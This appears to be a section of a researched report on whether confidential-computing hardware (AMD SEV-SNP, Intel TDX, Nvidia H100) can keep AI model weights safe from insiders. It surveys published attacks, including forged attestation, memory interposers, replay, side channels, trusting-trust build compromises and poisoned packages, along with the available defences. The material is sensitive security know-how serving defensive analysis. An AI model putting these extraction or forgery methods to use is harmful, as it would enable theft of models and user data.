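The larger number of published attacks on AMD in 2026 does not show that Intel's equivalent, TDX, is safer. Schlüter and colleagues considered looking for a similar flaw in Intel's chips but gave up because Intel keeps the relevant checks secret, whereas AMD had published source code and documentation that made its design much easier to study. Schlüter and Shinde (2026) say on the Staleus website that the attack does not apply to TDX, which does not depend on a separate security processor. Whether something like BreakFAST would work on Intel's chips is still unknown.

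Much of the evidence about TDX comes from reviews that Intel conducted with its largest customers. Google (2023) examined the first version and found flaws. It had no access to the microcode, the lowest-level instructions inside the processor, and acknowledged that parts of its review were "based on trust". Microsoft and Intel later reviewed version 1.5. According to Intel, the reviewers considered 29 possible lines of attack and confirmed six vulnerabilities. Three of them undermined TDX's central guarantee by letting an attacker either forge attestation data or take over the TDX module, the program that enforces the isolation.

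Google then spent five months of 2025 on another review of TDX with Intel, according to Intel's *Safeguarding Foundational Technologies*. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues, 2026) focused on features added since the first version. SecurityWeek reported that the review identified five vulnerabilities and 35 lesser bugs, weaknesses and possible improvements.

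The worst of the five, CVE-2025-30513, was in live migration, which moves a running virtual machine to another server. A malicious host could turn on debug mode by changing the machine's attributes after the TDX module had checked them but before it used them. The host could then read everything in the machine, even if the machine had completed attestation, according to CRN's *Intel: Google Helped Us Find Vulnerabilities In Xeon's TDX Security Feature*. As with the AMD flaws, the attacker needs control of the host and gains much the same power.

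Intel (2026) released fixes on 10 February and rated the group of flaws "high", a higher rating than AMD gave Staleus for a similar outcome. On 11 August, Intel (2026) published an advisory, also rated "high", about further flaws in the TDX module. Academic researchers have attacked TDX too, and Gu and colleagues cite examples from 2024 to 2026.

The number of flaws found depends heavily on who looked and what they could see. Google and Microsoft had Intel's help, whereas the ETH Zurich group worked out much of AMD's design from the outside. Still, Intel's and AMD's products have both had flaws that let a host read a virtual machine after it had passed attestation.

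### What the Nvidia study adds

Researchers have published much less about Nvidia's GPU isolation. Gu and colleagues ran their tests on a server with two AMD EPYC 9634 processors and eight H100s, giving one GPU at a time to a confidential virtual machine. They repeated the tests with two operating systems and two versions of Nvidia's driver. They monitored the open-source part of the driver and intercepted calls to the closed parts.

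The weaknesses described earlier did not give the researchers any weights or users' data. That is mildly encouraging, but the GPU's firmware is closed and the test server did not support the eight-GPU mode a large model would need.

Their threat model implies an easier route for an attacker, because the confidential virtual machine holds the code and data before they reach the GPU and has full authority to configure the GPU. Anyone who breaks AMD's or Intel's isolation can therefore get the weights without attacking Nvidia's chip. The EPYC 9634 belongs to a series that AMD lists as affected by all four of the 2026 attacks, so if a server like this one lacked the fixes, Nvidia's protections would not have kept a malicious host away from the model.

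Gu and colleagues add that many known attacks on Nvidia GPUs work only if the attacker can use the same GPU as the victim. A host that had broken into the virtual machine would have that access too.

### Side channels

Side channels remain even if the isolation works perfectly, because the host still decides when a virtual machine runs and can observe how long its work takes and which areas of memory it uses. For example, a program might check a password one character at a time and stop at the first mistake. A guess with the first three characters right takes slightly longer to fail than one that is wrong from the start, so someone who can time the program precisely can work out the password character by character.

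The usual remedy is constant-time code, which does the same work whatever the secret is. The program would compare every character even after finding a mistake.

Encrypted memory can also be a side channel. In SEV-SNP, the same data at the same address produces the same encrypted text, so a host that watches the encrypted memory can tell when a value returns to an earlier one. In *Heracles*, Schlüter, Wech and Shinde (2025) learned more about the contents of encrypted pages by using the hypervisor's ability to move them. Their Fabricked paper cites two earlier attacks, Hypertheft and Ciphersteal, which used visible encrypted text to extract a neural network's weights and its users' inputs.

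AMD leaves much of the work of defending against side channels to its customers. AMD's *SNPeek* (2026) responds to a toolkit that measures how much a malicious host can learn from side channels on production servers. AMD classes all the toolkit's techniques as known, documented and outside its threat model. It tells software developers to use constant-time algorithms and to avoid reading memory in patterns that depend on a secret. In *Quality-of-Service Feature Side Channels*, AMD takes the same position on features that let the host monitor and divide up the cache and memory bandwidth.

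The policy is defensible for cryptographic software. A chip that disguised all timing would be very slow, and specialists already know how to write encryption code that runs in constant time. The policy is much harder to follow for an AI service. Before a model processes a question, for example, a program called a tokeniser splits the text into pieces and looks each one up in a table, so the memory it reads depends on what the user wrote. A developer would have to find and rewrite every such step in software that mostly came from other people.

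AMD's Zen 5 processors can hide encrypted memory from the host and restrict what the host learns from performance counters, which addresses two of the attack routes in the SNPeek research. Customers with older chips still have to protect their own software.

### How much patching helps

AMD released fixes for its main server processors before each of the four attacks became public, and Intel has patched the flaws that Google found. SecurityWeek thought it unlikely that anyone would use StackWarp against real customers, though it named a cloud provider's rogue employees as possible attackers. On this view, the flaws are routine, and customers are safe if they keep their servers up to date.

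Customers can check some of this because an attestation report includes version numbers for the chip's firmware and microcode. For the EPYC 9005 series, AMD tells customers to require hexadecimal values of at least 51 for microcode, to exclude StackWarp, and at least 5 for SNP firmware, to exclude Fabricked. The server on which Schlüter and colleagues demonstrated Fabricked had microcode ending in 16, so a key server that enforced the microcode rule would have rejected it. Someone has to add a rule like this after each new bulletin, and the rules are useful only while attackers cannot also forge the version numbers.

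AMD does not always publish the number to require. Its Staleus bulletin lists none, and AMD removed the numbers from its BreakFAST bulletin on 24 September 2026 without giving a reason. For the EPYC 9004 and 9005 series, the fixes for Fabricked, BreakFAST and Staleus arrived in the same firmware releases, so a server that meets the Fabricked requirement probably has all three. AMD has not confirmed this, so a cautious customer would have to ask the cloud provider.

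The provider also has to install the fix. AMD sends new firmware to server manufacturers, who adapt it for their boards, and each host's administrators then apply it. A customer cannot do this from inside a virtual machine. Google Cloud told its customers that it had already dealt with Fabricked and that they needed to do nothing. Customers therefore have to rely on the provider's administrators, even though the isolation is meant to remove the need to trust them.

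Developers who run their own servers have to track updates themselves. In late 2026, Debian's *CVE-2025-29943* still listed the microcode packages in two stable releases of the operating system as vulnerable to StackWarp, although newer branches had the fix. An operator could install the update another way, or turn off the second thread on each core, which blocks the attack but usually reduces performance somewhat.

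Schlüter and colleagues reported Fabricked to AMD on 3 August 2025, and AMD acknowledged it 11 days later. Manufacturers received the first fix on 26 November, and customers learned of the flaw on 14 April 2026, more than eight months after the report. Disclosing StackWarp took almost ten months. Publishing sooner would have helped attackers while most servers were still vulnerable, so some delay was justified. But the researchers note that cloud providers have to learn of such flaws before their customers do, even though a provider is one of the possible attackers. An administrator who learned of Fabricked from an early warning could have exploited it before installing the fix.

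Patching a flaw cannot recover a model that somebody has already copied. A developer needs to find out whether anyone knew of the flaw before the fix, but a forged attestation would leave little evidence either way.

Confidential computing still reduces the number of insiders who can steal a model from the host. On a fully updated server, someone with root needs a flaw that the chip maker has not yet fixed, and finding one has taken specialists months. Servers that miss an update lose much of this protection, because the code for StackWarp, Fabricked and Staleus is public.

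## What can someone with physical access to the servers still do?

A technician at a rack can unplug a server, damage it or take its disks. Encryption can only keep the stolen files unreadable. The running model and its keys are harder to get because confidential computing also encrypts the server's memory. In 2025 and 2026, researchers got past that encryption on Intel and AMD servers with interposers placed between the processor and a memory module. Two of the attacks worked on fully updated Intel machines because they exploit the lack of a protection that chip makers deliberately left out.

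### What memory encryption on servers leaves out

Intel's first TEE, Software Guard Extensions (SGX), protected selected parts of a program instead of a whole virtual machine. According to *Secure Scattered Memory* (2024), designs like the original SGX gave each 64-byte block of memory a version number and used it in the encryption, so the same value looked different each time the processor stored it. A tree of version numbers let the processor detect when somebody had replaced a block with an older copy.

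The tree slowed programs down because the processor had to fetch several levels of it from memory. Each extra level let the tree protect eight times as much memory, as Johnson, Makaram and colleagues (2025) explain in *Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms*, which Intel first published in 2021. The move to servers raised the limit on protected memory from 512 megabytes to 1 terabyte, a factor of 2,048. The old design would have needed about four more levels to cover that increase, since 8³ = 512 and 8⁴ = 4,096.

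Intel removed the tree instead. Its server processors use AES-XTS, an encryption method originally designed for storage, which adds only a small delay to each memory access. AMD's confidential virtual machines use the same method. Johnson and colleagues acknowledged that Intel's new design still kept out attackers who controlled only the software, but did not stop someone with special hardware from altering memory or restoring old data. They also acknowledged that it kept data secret from that person only if they saw the encrypted version no more than once.

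AES-XTS has this weakness because it is deterministic. With the same key, the same value at the same address always produces the same encrypted text. Suppose a program stores a user's permission at one address, with 0 for blocked and 1 for allowed. The encrypted values in the table are invented and much shorter than real ones.

| Step | Value the program stores | Encrypted text in memory |
|---|---|---|
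| 1 | 0 | 6be1 |
| 2 | 1 | d407 |
| 3 | 0 | 6be1 |
| 4 | 1 | d407 |

An observer who sees only the last column can tell that the permission keeps switching between two values. An observer who also knows that it started at 0 can read every later value. The same 0 would look different at another address, so the observer needs a separate dictionary for each address. Intel (2026) describes this problem in its documentation and suggests that programmers add a random value each time they store sensitive data, which takes extra memory.

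This would be a poor way to read a model's weights directly. The encryption works on blocks of 16 bytes, enough for eight two-byte weights, and eight weights can take so many combinations of values that few blocks would repeat. Encryption keys are a better target because programs often process them in small steps with few possible values, and one key can decrypt the whole model.

The processor also can't detect when encrypted data is out of date. If an interposer stopped the update at step 3 from reaching memory, the program would read the old d407, decrypt it correctly as 1, and keep letting a blocked user in. Security researchers call this reuse of old data a replay attack and the missing guarantee freshness.

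Even encrypting memory with fresh random values would not hide which parts of it a program uses. *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (2019) showed that memory addresses leave the processor unencrypted, so an observer can see a program's memory accesses, including a tokeniser's lookups.

### Four attacks with interposers

Each attack in the table also requires control of the host's software. The usual threat model for TEEs already assumes an attacker has this control, so physical access is the only additional capability the attacks require. DDR4 and DDR5 are successive generations of server memory.

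| Attack | Memory | Equipment cost | Root on the host needed? | Products affected | Result | Vendor response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (2025) | DDR4 | About $50 | Yes | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Read and altered protected memory | Intel: out of scope, but newer chips offer a partial defence |
| WireTap (2025) | DDR4 | Under $1,000 | Yes | Intel SGX | Extracted an attestation key | Intel: out of scope |
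| TEE.fail (2025) | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Yes | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP; Nvidia's GPU protection indirectly | Extracted keys and forged Intel attestation reports | Intel and AMD: out of scope; AMD plans no fix |
| DDRop (2026) | DDR5 | $159 in parts | Yes | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Read other virtual machines and forged measurements on TDX; more limited on AMD | Intel and AMD: out of scope |

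WireTap and TEE.fail are passive attacks that only observe the traffic between processor and memory, while Battering RAM and DDRop actively interfere with it. The WireTap researchers told The Hacker News (2025) that their attack mainly breached confidentiality and Battering RAM mainly integrity, but that both exploited deterministic encryption.

Neither of the two DDR4 attacks works on DDR5, which current cloud servers use, so they matter mainly for older machines. But the hardware for one of them, Battering RAM, cost less than 50 euros, according to KU Leuven, the Belgian university whose researchers helped develop the attack.

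### Forged reports from fully updated machines

In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) extended WireTap's approach to DDR5 memory, using equipment they built from second-hand parts for less than $1,000. Earlier research had put the cost of such a set-up at about $170,000, and companies that relied on TEEs had often argued that physical attacks required an expensive laboratory.

The most serious result concerned Intel's attestation. Intel certifies a key for each server, and that key is used to approve a second key, which signs the attestation reports. The same Intel program protects the certified key for both SGX and TDX. The researchers extracted the certified key by observing a single signature, on machines that Intel's system rated as fully up to date. They could then approve their own signing keys and produce a valid report with any contents they chose.

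In the earlier example, a cloud administrator with a stolen Intel key could have an ordinary program present a report with the approved measurement, 9f3c, without starting a confidential virtual machine. The key server would then send the program the key to the weights.

The researchers also bypassed Nvidia's protection without attacking a GPU. They tested dstack, software from Phala Network for running applications inside TDX, and presented an Nvidia attestation from a different computer as their own. A tool for hosting notebooks and a front end for a language model then passed Nvidia's attestation while running without TEE protection.

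The borrowed report could come from a genuine Nvidia GPU, but the verifier relied on the processor's report to confirm that trustworthy software on the same machine was using that GPU. Once the researchers could forge the processor's report, the GPU's report was little evidence of where the work was running. An AI company might link the two reports more carefully than dstack did, but this wouldn't help if the link depended on software verified only by the forged report.

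Secret Network, a blockchain that runs private transactions inside SGX, uses one master key for all the computers that validate them. Chuang and colleagues extracted one computer's own key directly from its protected memory and used it to get the master key, so better protection for Intel's attestation key would not have stopped them. An AI service that gave every server the same decryption key would have a similar weakness.

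The AMD result was narrower because the signing keys the researchers recovered belonged to OpenSSL, an encryption library running inside a confidential virtual machine, and not to AMD's attestation system. The attack worked even though OpenSSL was using constant-time code and AMD's Zen 5 processor was hiding its encrypted memory from the hypervisor. Both are sensible defences against an administrator who works remotely, but neither stopped an interposer from observing the encrypted data on its way to memory.

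### Why one stolen key can affect other machines

Each Intel platform has its own attestation key, so stealing one does not reveal the others. But as Keysight (2025) explains, someone who receives an attestation report cannot tell whether it came from the original processor or from a thief with a copy of its key, a problem security specialists call "break once, run everywhere".

Suppose a developer keeps its servers in a guarded building, and its key server accepts any genuine, fully updated Intel processor. Without anyone entering the building, a thief could buy a similar server, extract its key at home, and then forge reports on any computer. The thief would still need a connection to the key server and a copy of the encrypted weights, but an administrator at the developer or its cloud provider might be able to supply both.

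Intel could revoke the stolen key's certificate, but only if it learned of the theft. Until then, requiring the latest firmware would not exclude the forged reports, because the attack does not depend on old firmware and the reports would describe a fully updated machine.

### A small device that needs one visit

TEE.fail's equipment was bulky, and the researchers had to slow the memory down to use it, which would have made the attack easier to notice in a working data centre. In September 2026, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues announced *DDRop*, a compact interposer that runs at normal DDR5 speed. An attacker needs one brief visit to install it and does the rest through software. The parts cost $159 per device in a batch of ten, excluding research and labour.

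The DDRop attack blocks chosen memory updates, so the processor keeps using old data. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports the researchers' claim that it is the first active interposer attack on DDR5 and the first to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system.

On TDX, the researchers used the old data to take control of the tables that determine which memory a virtual machine can use. They could then turn on debug mode in someone else's virtual machine, with a 50% chance of success per attempt, and copy its memory unencrypted. Afterwards they restored the original settings, and the victim's attestation status did not change.

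They also started their own virtual machine and replaced its recorded measurement with an approved machine's. In the weights example, the administrator's altered software, which measures 41d8, would then report 9f3c. Unlike a key stolen with TEE.fail, this forgery works only on the server that contains the interposer, so removing the interposer stops it.

According to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*, the effect on AMD's SEV-SNP is more limited, and no simple software patch can fix any of the affected products. The researchers have published the design and code, which lets other specialists check the work but also makes it easier to copy.

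### Are physical attacks part of the bargain?

Intel and AMD accept the findings but say their products were never meant to stop such attacks. Intel said it would not issue a CVE number for WireTap or Battering RAM, and pointed to the limits described in its 2021 paper. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) took the same position on DDR5. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announced no plans for a fix because physical attacks are outside SEV-SNP's threat model.

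The companies have a reasonable case. Johnson and colleagues stated the limits four years before WireTap, and the older design could not have protected the large virtual machines that customers wanted without making them much slower. A cloud customer who trusts the physical security of the provider's building but worries about hackers and remote administrators still gets most of the promised protection.

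The researchers reply that many customers use TEEs because they do not trust whoever runs the building. Chuang and colleagues point to blockchain networks that let anyone join from a home computer that passes attestation. BuilderNet, for example, uses TDX in software that assembles Ethereum transactions worth millions of dollars a month. The researchers showed that a dishonest operator could extract its secret settings and profit by trading ahead of other people's transactions.

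The same objection applies to the cloud. Johnson and colleagues wrote that most hardware owners would like to tell customers "you don't have to trust us to not reveal your data", whether the disclosure is deliberate or accidental. But a few pages later, their comparison excludes an owner who attaches hardware to the memory. SecurityWeek likewise described SGX and SEV-SNP as meant to protect data even from malicious insiders. A customer could easily miss that this covers insiders who attack through software but not those who attach an interposer to the memory.

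Nvidia's position is less consistent. According to an article reproduced by Wombatech (2025), all three chip makers exclude physical attacks from their threat models. But Nertney's 2023 white paper for Nvidia listed interposers on main memory among the "basic" physical attacks that the H100's design would prevent. TEE.fail contradicts that claim, which depended on Intel's and AMD's encryption.

A vendor does not owe customers a fix for an attack it calls out of scope, but the attack may still be possible in an AI company's data centre.

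### The technician and the administrator

In a well-run data centre, technicians who can open servers should have no root access, and administrators with root should rarely enter the building, so neither could carry out these attacks alone on the site's own servers. De Meulemeester and colleagues list rogue technicians, system administrators and contractors with rack access as possible attackers. They also mention government-compelled access and interposers installed during delivery.

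Giving rack access and root to different people can reduce the chance of an attack that requires both. If 20 people have both kinds of access, and each has a 1% chance of being disloyal, the chance that at least one is disloyal is about 18%. If 20 technicians have only rack access and 20 other people have only root, an attack needs at least one disloyal person in each group, and the chance of that is 0.18 × 0.18, or about 3%. The real chance could be higher if the same foreign service recruits in both groups. A technician could also gain both kinds of access by stealing an administrator's password.

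Small sites may not be able to keep physical access separate from root access. An engineer who replaces a memory module at three in the morning may also need to log in to check that the server works. If the company gives that engineer permanent root access to save time, the engineer will have both kinds of access that the attacks require.

The four attacks would be useful to different insiders. DDRop suits someone who has a few minutes at a working server and an accomplice with root. TEE.fail suits someone who can work undisturbed on another machine, if the developer's key server will accept that machine. An engineer who already has root inside the virtual machine doesn't need any of these attacks.

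### What the defences leave open

The best defense against a key stolen elsewhere is a list of approved processors. Chuang and colleagues suggest that users name the individual chips they know to be in secure buildings and send secrets only to those. A thief who bought a server would then be unable to use its key to obtain the secrets. Intel similarly suggests that platform owners show which machines they control by identifying the certificates they hold.

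The list does not help if an insider attacks a server already on it. A key taken from an approved server would keep working elsewhere until somebody removed that server from the list. Anyone who can edit the list could also add a machine at home, so changes to it need several approvals, like changes to the list of accepted software. A large operator would have to update the list whenever a technician replaced a processor, a modest burden for a company that already keeps an inventory.

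Proof of location has a similar purpose. Chuang and colleagues report that some users of TEEs have begun to check that their hardware is in a recognised cloud data centre. This check excludes a machine in somebody's home without requiring a list of every chip, but it doesn't protect against people who can open servers in the approved building. Like the location checks proposed for AI chips, it can also fail if a thief has copied the signing key.

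Locked racks reduce the number of people who can install an interposer. Tamper-evident seals can warn security staff that someone has opened a server, although they do not prevent it. If a seal is broken, the company should stop sending keys to that server until someone has inspected it, and replace any keys it might have leaked. DDRop takes minutes to install, so a weekly inspection could leave an attacker several days to work.

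When technicians work in pairs, a dishonest one needs an accomplice or a distracted colleague. The rule works better if the second technician can recognise which parts belong in the server and doesn't report to the first. Cameras help investigators identify who was there, as they allegedly did in OpenAI's bugging case, but only after someone notices that something is wrong.

There is little public evidence about how often these measures would catch an interposer. They are still worth having, because the attacks require someone to handle the hardware, which is much harder in a guarded building than with a home server. None of them helps much if the operator itself wants to read a customer's data, since it hires the guards and controls the recordings.

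Some customers can now use memory encryption with integrity checks as a technical defence. Intel offers it on its fifth-generation Xeon processors and on the Xeon 6 models with performance cores. The processor stores a check value of about 28 bits with each 64-byte block and tests it when reading the block back. A random alteration would pass about once in 268 million attempts. The check values use space that normally holds error-correction data, so they don't slow memory traffic, but they make the server less able to recover from memory faults.

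Intel says the feature gives extra protection against attacks like Battering RAM. It doesn't address TEE.fail, which only observes memory, and it doesn't prevent replay, because an old block still matches its old check value. With the feature enabled, attackers should no longer be able to use DDRop to tamper with a virtual machine that has a different encryption key, but De Meulemeester and colleagues say they could still forge the measurement of their own virtual machine. A developer who relied on attestation to decide whether to release weights would still be exposed.

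Complete protection would require encryption whose output changes with every write and a way to detect when old data has been replayed. Intel told the TEE.fail researchers that it could not change the encryption in current processors through an update. De Meulemeester (2025), in slides on the earlier *BadRAM* attack, noted that Intel, AMD and Arm had all abandoned the stronger cryptography. Some academic designs suggest that it may now reduce performance less than it used to. *Secure Scattered Memory* reported replay protection with performance about 10% below that of AES-XTS, but it is a research design that customers can't buy.

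AMD has started to build tamper detection into some of its other chips. According to TechRadar's *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips*, the new Versal models have a layer of sensors on the back and will not start if somebody damages or removes it. AMD does not expect to have samples until the second half of 2027, and the chips are for uses such as defence and network equipment. The sensors protect the chip itself, so similar sensors on a server processor would not necessarily detect an interposer on the memory outside it.

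### Memory inside the GPU package

The H100's memory is sealed inside its package, so there is no slot for an interposer. De Meulemeester's slides list tightly integrated memory as another fundamental remedy, though an inflexible one, because the package limits how much memory fits and owners cannot add more later. However, the H100's memory is unencrypted, so anyone who managed to tap the connections inside the package could read the weights directly.

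Little is publicly known about how difficult that would be, and Nvidia does not claim that the H100 would resist it. Research on other chips shows that a sealed package does not always protect the secrets inside. TechRadar describes a September 2026 case in which a researcher recovered part of the secret configuration of an older AMD programmable chip by examining the back of the silicon with light. AMD said the chip's threat model did not cover this kind of access. Copying hundreds of gigabytes of weights is very different from reading one small secret this way, and an attacker would probably need a specialist laboratory and a server whose absence nobody would notice.

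Attackers can sometimes corrupt GPU memory without physical access by using Rowhammer, a software technique that accesses memory cells so often that neighbouring cells change value. *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (Schneier, 2026) described two new versions, GDDRHammer and GeForge. On an RTX 3060 graphics card, GeForge corrupted the GPU's memory and used that to gain root on the host. GeForge's researchers said both attacks could do the same on a professional RTX 6000 card. Both cards have their memory outside the GPU package, so the results don't establish that an H100 or a newer data-centre GPU has the same weakness.

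A thief may be able to steal the weights without attacking the package. The weights pass through the server's main memory on their way to the GPU, and DDRop can expose them there on a TDX server.

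## What if the hardware or software was compromised before it arrived?

A developer that guards its building and keeps technicians away from administrators' accounts can still install a server that somebody altered months earlier. The people who could have altered it work for chip makers, server manufacturers, delivery firms and open-source software projects, and the developer has vetted few of them.

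### What attestation covers

The table lists the main parts of a server that runs a confidential virtual machine with an Nvidia GPU.

| Part | Usual supplier | What attestation establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design and manufacture | The chip maker, its design suppliers and a chip factory | Nothing, because the chip itself produces the report |
| Device keys | The chip maker | That the chip maker certified the key; the customer must trust how staff handled it |
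| Processor firmware and microcode | AMD or Intel | Mainly the version; the customer must trust the contents |
| GPU firmware | Nvidia | A fingerprint that matches Nvidia's own reference value |
| Management controller and the host's start-up firmware | The server maker and specialist firmware companies | Normally nothing; the design treats both as possible attackers |
| Operating-system image and drivers in the virtual machine | A Linux distributor, Nvidia and the developer | A fingerprint, if the developer includes the whole image in the measurement |
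| Machine-learning packages | Open-source projects | A fingerprint if they are part of that image; nothing if the machine downloads them later |

A fingerprint can match even if the file was malicious from the start. To check a GPU, the verifier downloads a list of correct fingerprints from Nvidia and confirms that Nvidia signed it. If somebody at Nvidia slipped harmful code into an official release, the list would contain that release's fingerprint and the check would succeed.

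Outsiders also can't fully trace how firmware gets onto the GPU. Gu and colleagues could not find out how one of the GPU's security processors receives and updates its firmware. On some boards, a separate controller made by Microchip checks the first piece of GPU firmware before it runs, so the customer depends on Microchip too.

For ordinary servers, the correct fingerprints may not be available. Trusted platform modules have been able to record start-up software for two decades, but according to the security blog Unmitigated Risk, nobody built a system for distributing and updating the correct values to compare those records with. The blog cites a December 2025 survey in which 84% of respondents called checking attestation their main difficulty with confidential computing.

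### Thompson's compiler

Reading a program's source code isn't enough to show that the program is safe. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, explained why in his Turing Award lecture, which was about compilers, the programs that turn source code into files a computer can run. Programmers often write a compiler in the language it compiles, so they use each version of the compiler to compile the next.

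In *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), Thompson described changing a C compiler so that whenever it compiled the Unix login program, it added a second password that he knew. Anyone who read the compiler's source code would have noticed the change, so he also made the compiler recognise its own source code and insert both changes into any new compiler it produced. After compiling and installing this version once, he could delete both changes from the source. The installed compiler would still insert them when it compiled the clean source code, and the resulting compiler would still add the password to the login program.

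A reviewer could read every line of both programs' source code and find nothing wrong. Recompiling them would not help, because the compiler itself is compromised. Thompson concluded that people cannot trust code they did not entirely create themselves. He added that the same trick would work in other tools and in a processor's microcode, where it would be almost impossible to detect.

Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, gave a partial answer. A defender needs a second compiler, which can be slow and basic as long as it does not contain the same hidden change. Let A be the suspect compiler, s its source code and T the independent compiler, and let X(s) mean the file that compiler X produces from s. The defender calculates

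B = T(s)
C = B(s)

and checks whether C is identical to A.

A and B contain different machine instructions because different compilers produced them. But if A has not been tampered with, both do what s specifies, so they should produce the same file when they compile s. C should therefore match A exactly. If A has a hidden change that T lacks, C will not have it and the files will differ. The test assumes that A was meant to reproduce itself when compiling s, and that compiling the same source twice gives the same result.

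Wheeler tried this on GCC, a compiler used to build much of Linux, with Intel's compiler as T. The files did not match at first. After a long search, he found that GCC's build process had reused an old copy of one library instead of recompiling it, contrary to its documentation. Once he corrected this, the files were identical. He also used the method to detect a deliberate backdoor in a small compiler.

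The GCC result shows that the method works on a large program, and that an innocent mistake can cause a mismatch that takes a lot of work to explain. A match does not rule out harmful code in the source, since both compilers would reproduce it. To defeat the test, an attacker would have to plant the same change in whichever second compiler the defender chose, and the defender can keep that choice secret.

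In July 2026, Malka, Sharma and colleagues showed in *Trusting-Trust Attack against an Entire Linux Distribution through Binary Manipulation* that the attack does not need a compiler. The Linux distribution NixOS builds all its other software from a set of about twenty ready-made programs. This set includes strip, a tool that removes unneeded information from finished programs. The researchers replaced strip with a version that modified each later copy of itself and almost every other program it processed, although all the source code was clean.

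The researchers then built a complete graphical installer. Of the 3,791 programs in it that they could run from a command line, 3,790 displayed a harmless message the researchers had planted. The exception was Firefox, whose build process doesn't run strip. Every functional test passed.

Using two compilers would not reveal this change if both builds relied on the same altered copy of the strip tool. A reproducible build from the same starting set of binaries would copy the change exactly. Wheeler had suggested a broader test that treats every build tool as part of the compiler and replaces them all, though this takes more work. Another remedy is to shrink the starting set. The GNU Guix project has reduced its own to a few hundred bytes, from which it builds its tools using readable source code.

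At an AI company, whoever maintains the standard image used to build other software would be well placed to carry out such an attack, and the change could remain after they left. The experiment covered only one Linux distribution, and the researchers deliberately made their change easy to spot. It is not evidence that anyone has done this in practice.

### Compromised packages

Over about two years, a contributor using the name Jia Tan earned the trust of the volunteer who maintained XZ Utils, compression software included in most Linux systems, and became a co-maintainer. In February and March 2024, Jia Tan released two versions with a backdoor. On some systems, the backdoor let anyone with a particular secret key run commands through SSH, the usual service for remote administration. According to Malka and colleagues, the harmful code was hidden in supporting files and became active when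 the release was built, so people reviewing the ordinary source code would have missed it.

Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, found the backdoor because SSH logins on a test machine were about half a second too slow. By then it had mainly reached test versions of Linux distributions. Jia Tan had authorised access to the project and used it to do harm, so this was an insider attack on everyone who would have installed the software.

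In March 2026, attackers used stolen access to compromise LiteLLM, a package that programs use to send requests to different companies' language models. It has more than 95 million downloads a month, according to *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*. The *Incident Report* (2026) from PyPI, the main public library of Python packages, traces the attack to a publishing token exposed through a compromise of Trivy, a security scanner. Datadog Security Labs describes the attack as one step in a campaign that had already reached several other software projects. The attackers used the real LiteLLM project, so checking the package's name would not have helped.

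Two malicious versions of LiteLLM collected cloud passwords, SSH keys and other credentials. Schneier on Security's *Python Supply-Chain Compromise* (2026) explains that the harmful code in one of them ran whenever Python started, even if the program did not use LiteLLM. A mistake by the attackers caused the code to start endless copies of itself. Trend Micro's *Your AI Stack Just Handed Over Your Root Keys* reports that people discovered the attack when their machines crashed.

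On 30 April, somebody published two malicious versions of PyTorch Lightning, a package for training models. They stole credentials, and PyPI blocked them within hours. OSV's *Compromise of PyTorch Lightning PyPi Package Versions* (2026) rates the incident's severity 9.8 out of 10. Costa found in *Anatomy of the Lightning PyPI compromise* that the project's public code repository had no matching release and that the attacker had built the package on a different machine from the one used for genuine releases.

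These accounts of LiteLLM and Lightning describe stolen credentials and do not mention any altered model. But an engineer's credentials may give access to checkpoint storage, and code running inside a training job could change the model directly.

Developers face a similar problem when they start from someone else's model or data, which could already contain a backdoor. Reese and colleagues consider it impractical for any single organisation to vet all of this material fully.

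### Flaws in firmware and microcode

Nobody has shown that anyone planted the next two weaknesses, but an insider could have used them. Using the first did not require an account.

CVE-2024-54085, a flaw in AMI's management-controller firmware, which several server makers use, let anyone who could reach the controller over a network bypass its login. That person could then control the server remotely, install malicious firmware or leave the machine unable to start. The security company Eclypsium found the flaw while following up an earlier one in the same software, and disclosed it in March 2025. Eclypsium confirmed that the flaw affected HPE's Cray XD670, an eight-GPU server for AI work. In June 2025, CISA added the flaw to its list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited.

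AMI released a fix, but like AMD's firmware updates, it had to pass through each server maker and operator. Until the fix is installed, keeping management controllers on a separate network blocks most outsiders, but not the technicians and administrators who work on that network, including those authorized to access only a few servers.

The other flaw, CVE-2024-56161, affected several generations of AMD processors. These processors are supposed to load a microcode update only if AMD has signed it. Researchers at Google found that AMD's signature check relied on an unsuitable hash function, which let them load microcode they had written themselves. They announced the flaw in February 2025 and demonstrated it with an update that made the processor's random number generator always return four.

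According to Unmitigated Risk, a flaw in AMD's signature check let a malicious host load its own microcode under SEV-SNP. The attack required root on the host, which is the access that confidential computing is meant to protect against. AMD fixed the check, and customers can use attestation to confirm that a server has the update. Microcode loaded this way disappears when the processor restarts, so unlike malicious controller firmware, it would not survive on a server that changed hands.

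A flaw that exposes a key inside the chip can be impossible to repair. In March 2026 the researcher Mark Ermolov extracted a root key for SGX from an Intel Gemini Lake processor. The key is in the chip's fuses, so no update can replace it. Gemini Lake is a low-power chip for cheap computers, and the result does not show that Intel's server processors have the same weakness.

### Malicious changes to chips

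Laboratory experiments have shown that someone at a chip factory could add a backdoor that ordinary tests would miss. In *A2: Analog Malicious Hardware* (2016), Yang, Hicks and colleagues at the University of Michigan added a tiny circuit to the finished design of a simple processor and had the chip manufactured. An unusual pattern of activity slowly charged the circuit, which then gave an ordinary program the highest level of privilege. None of the normal programs the researchers ran triggered it.

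Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues had proposed an even less visible change in 2013. They altered only the chemical treatment of some transistors, leaving the wiring as it was. In their design for a random number generator, the output became much easier to guess but still passed standard statistical tests.

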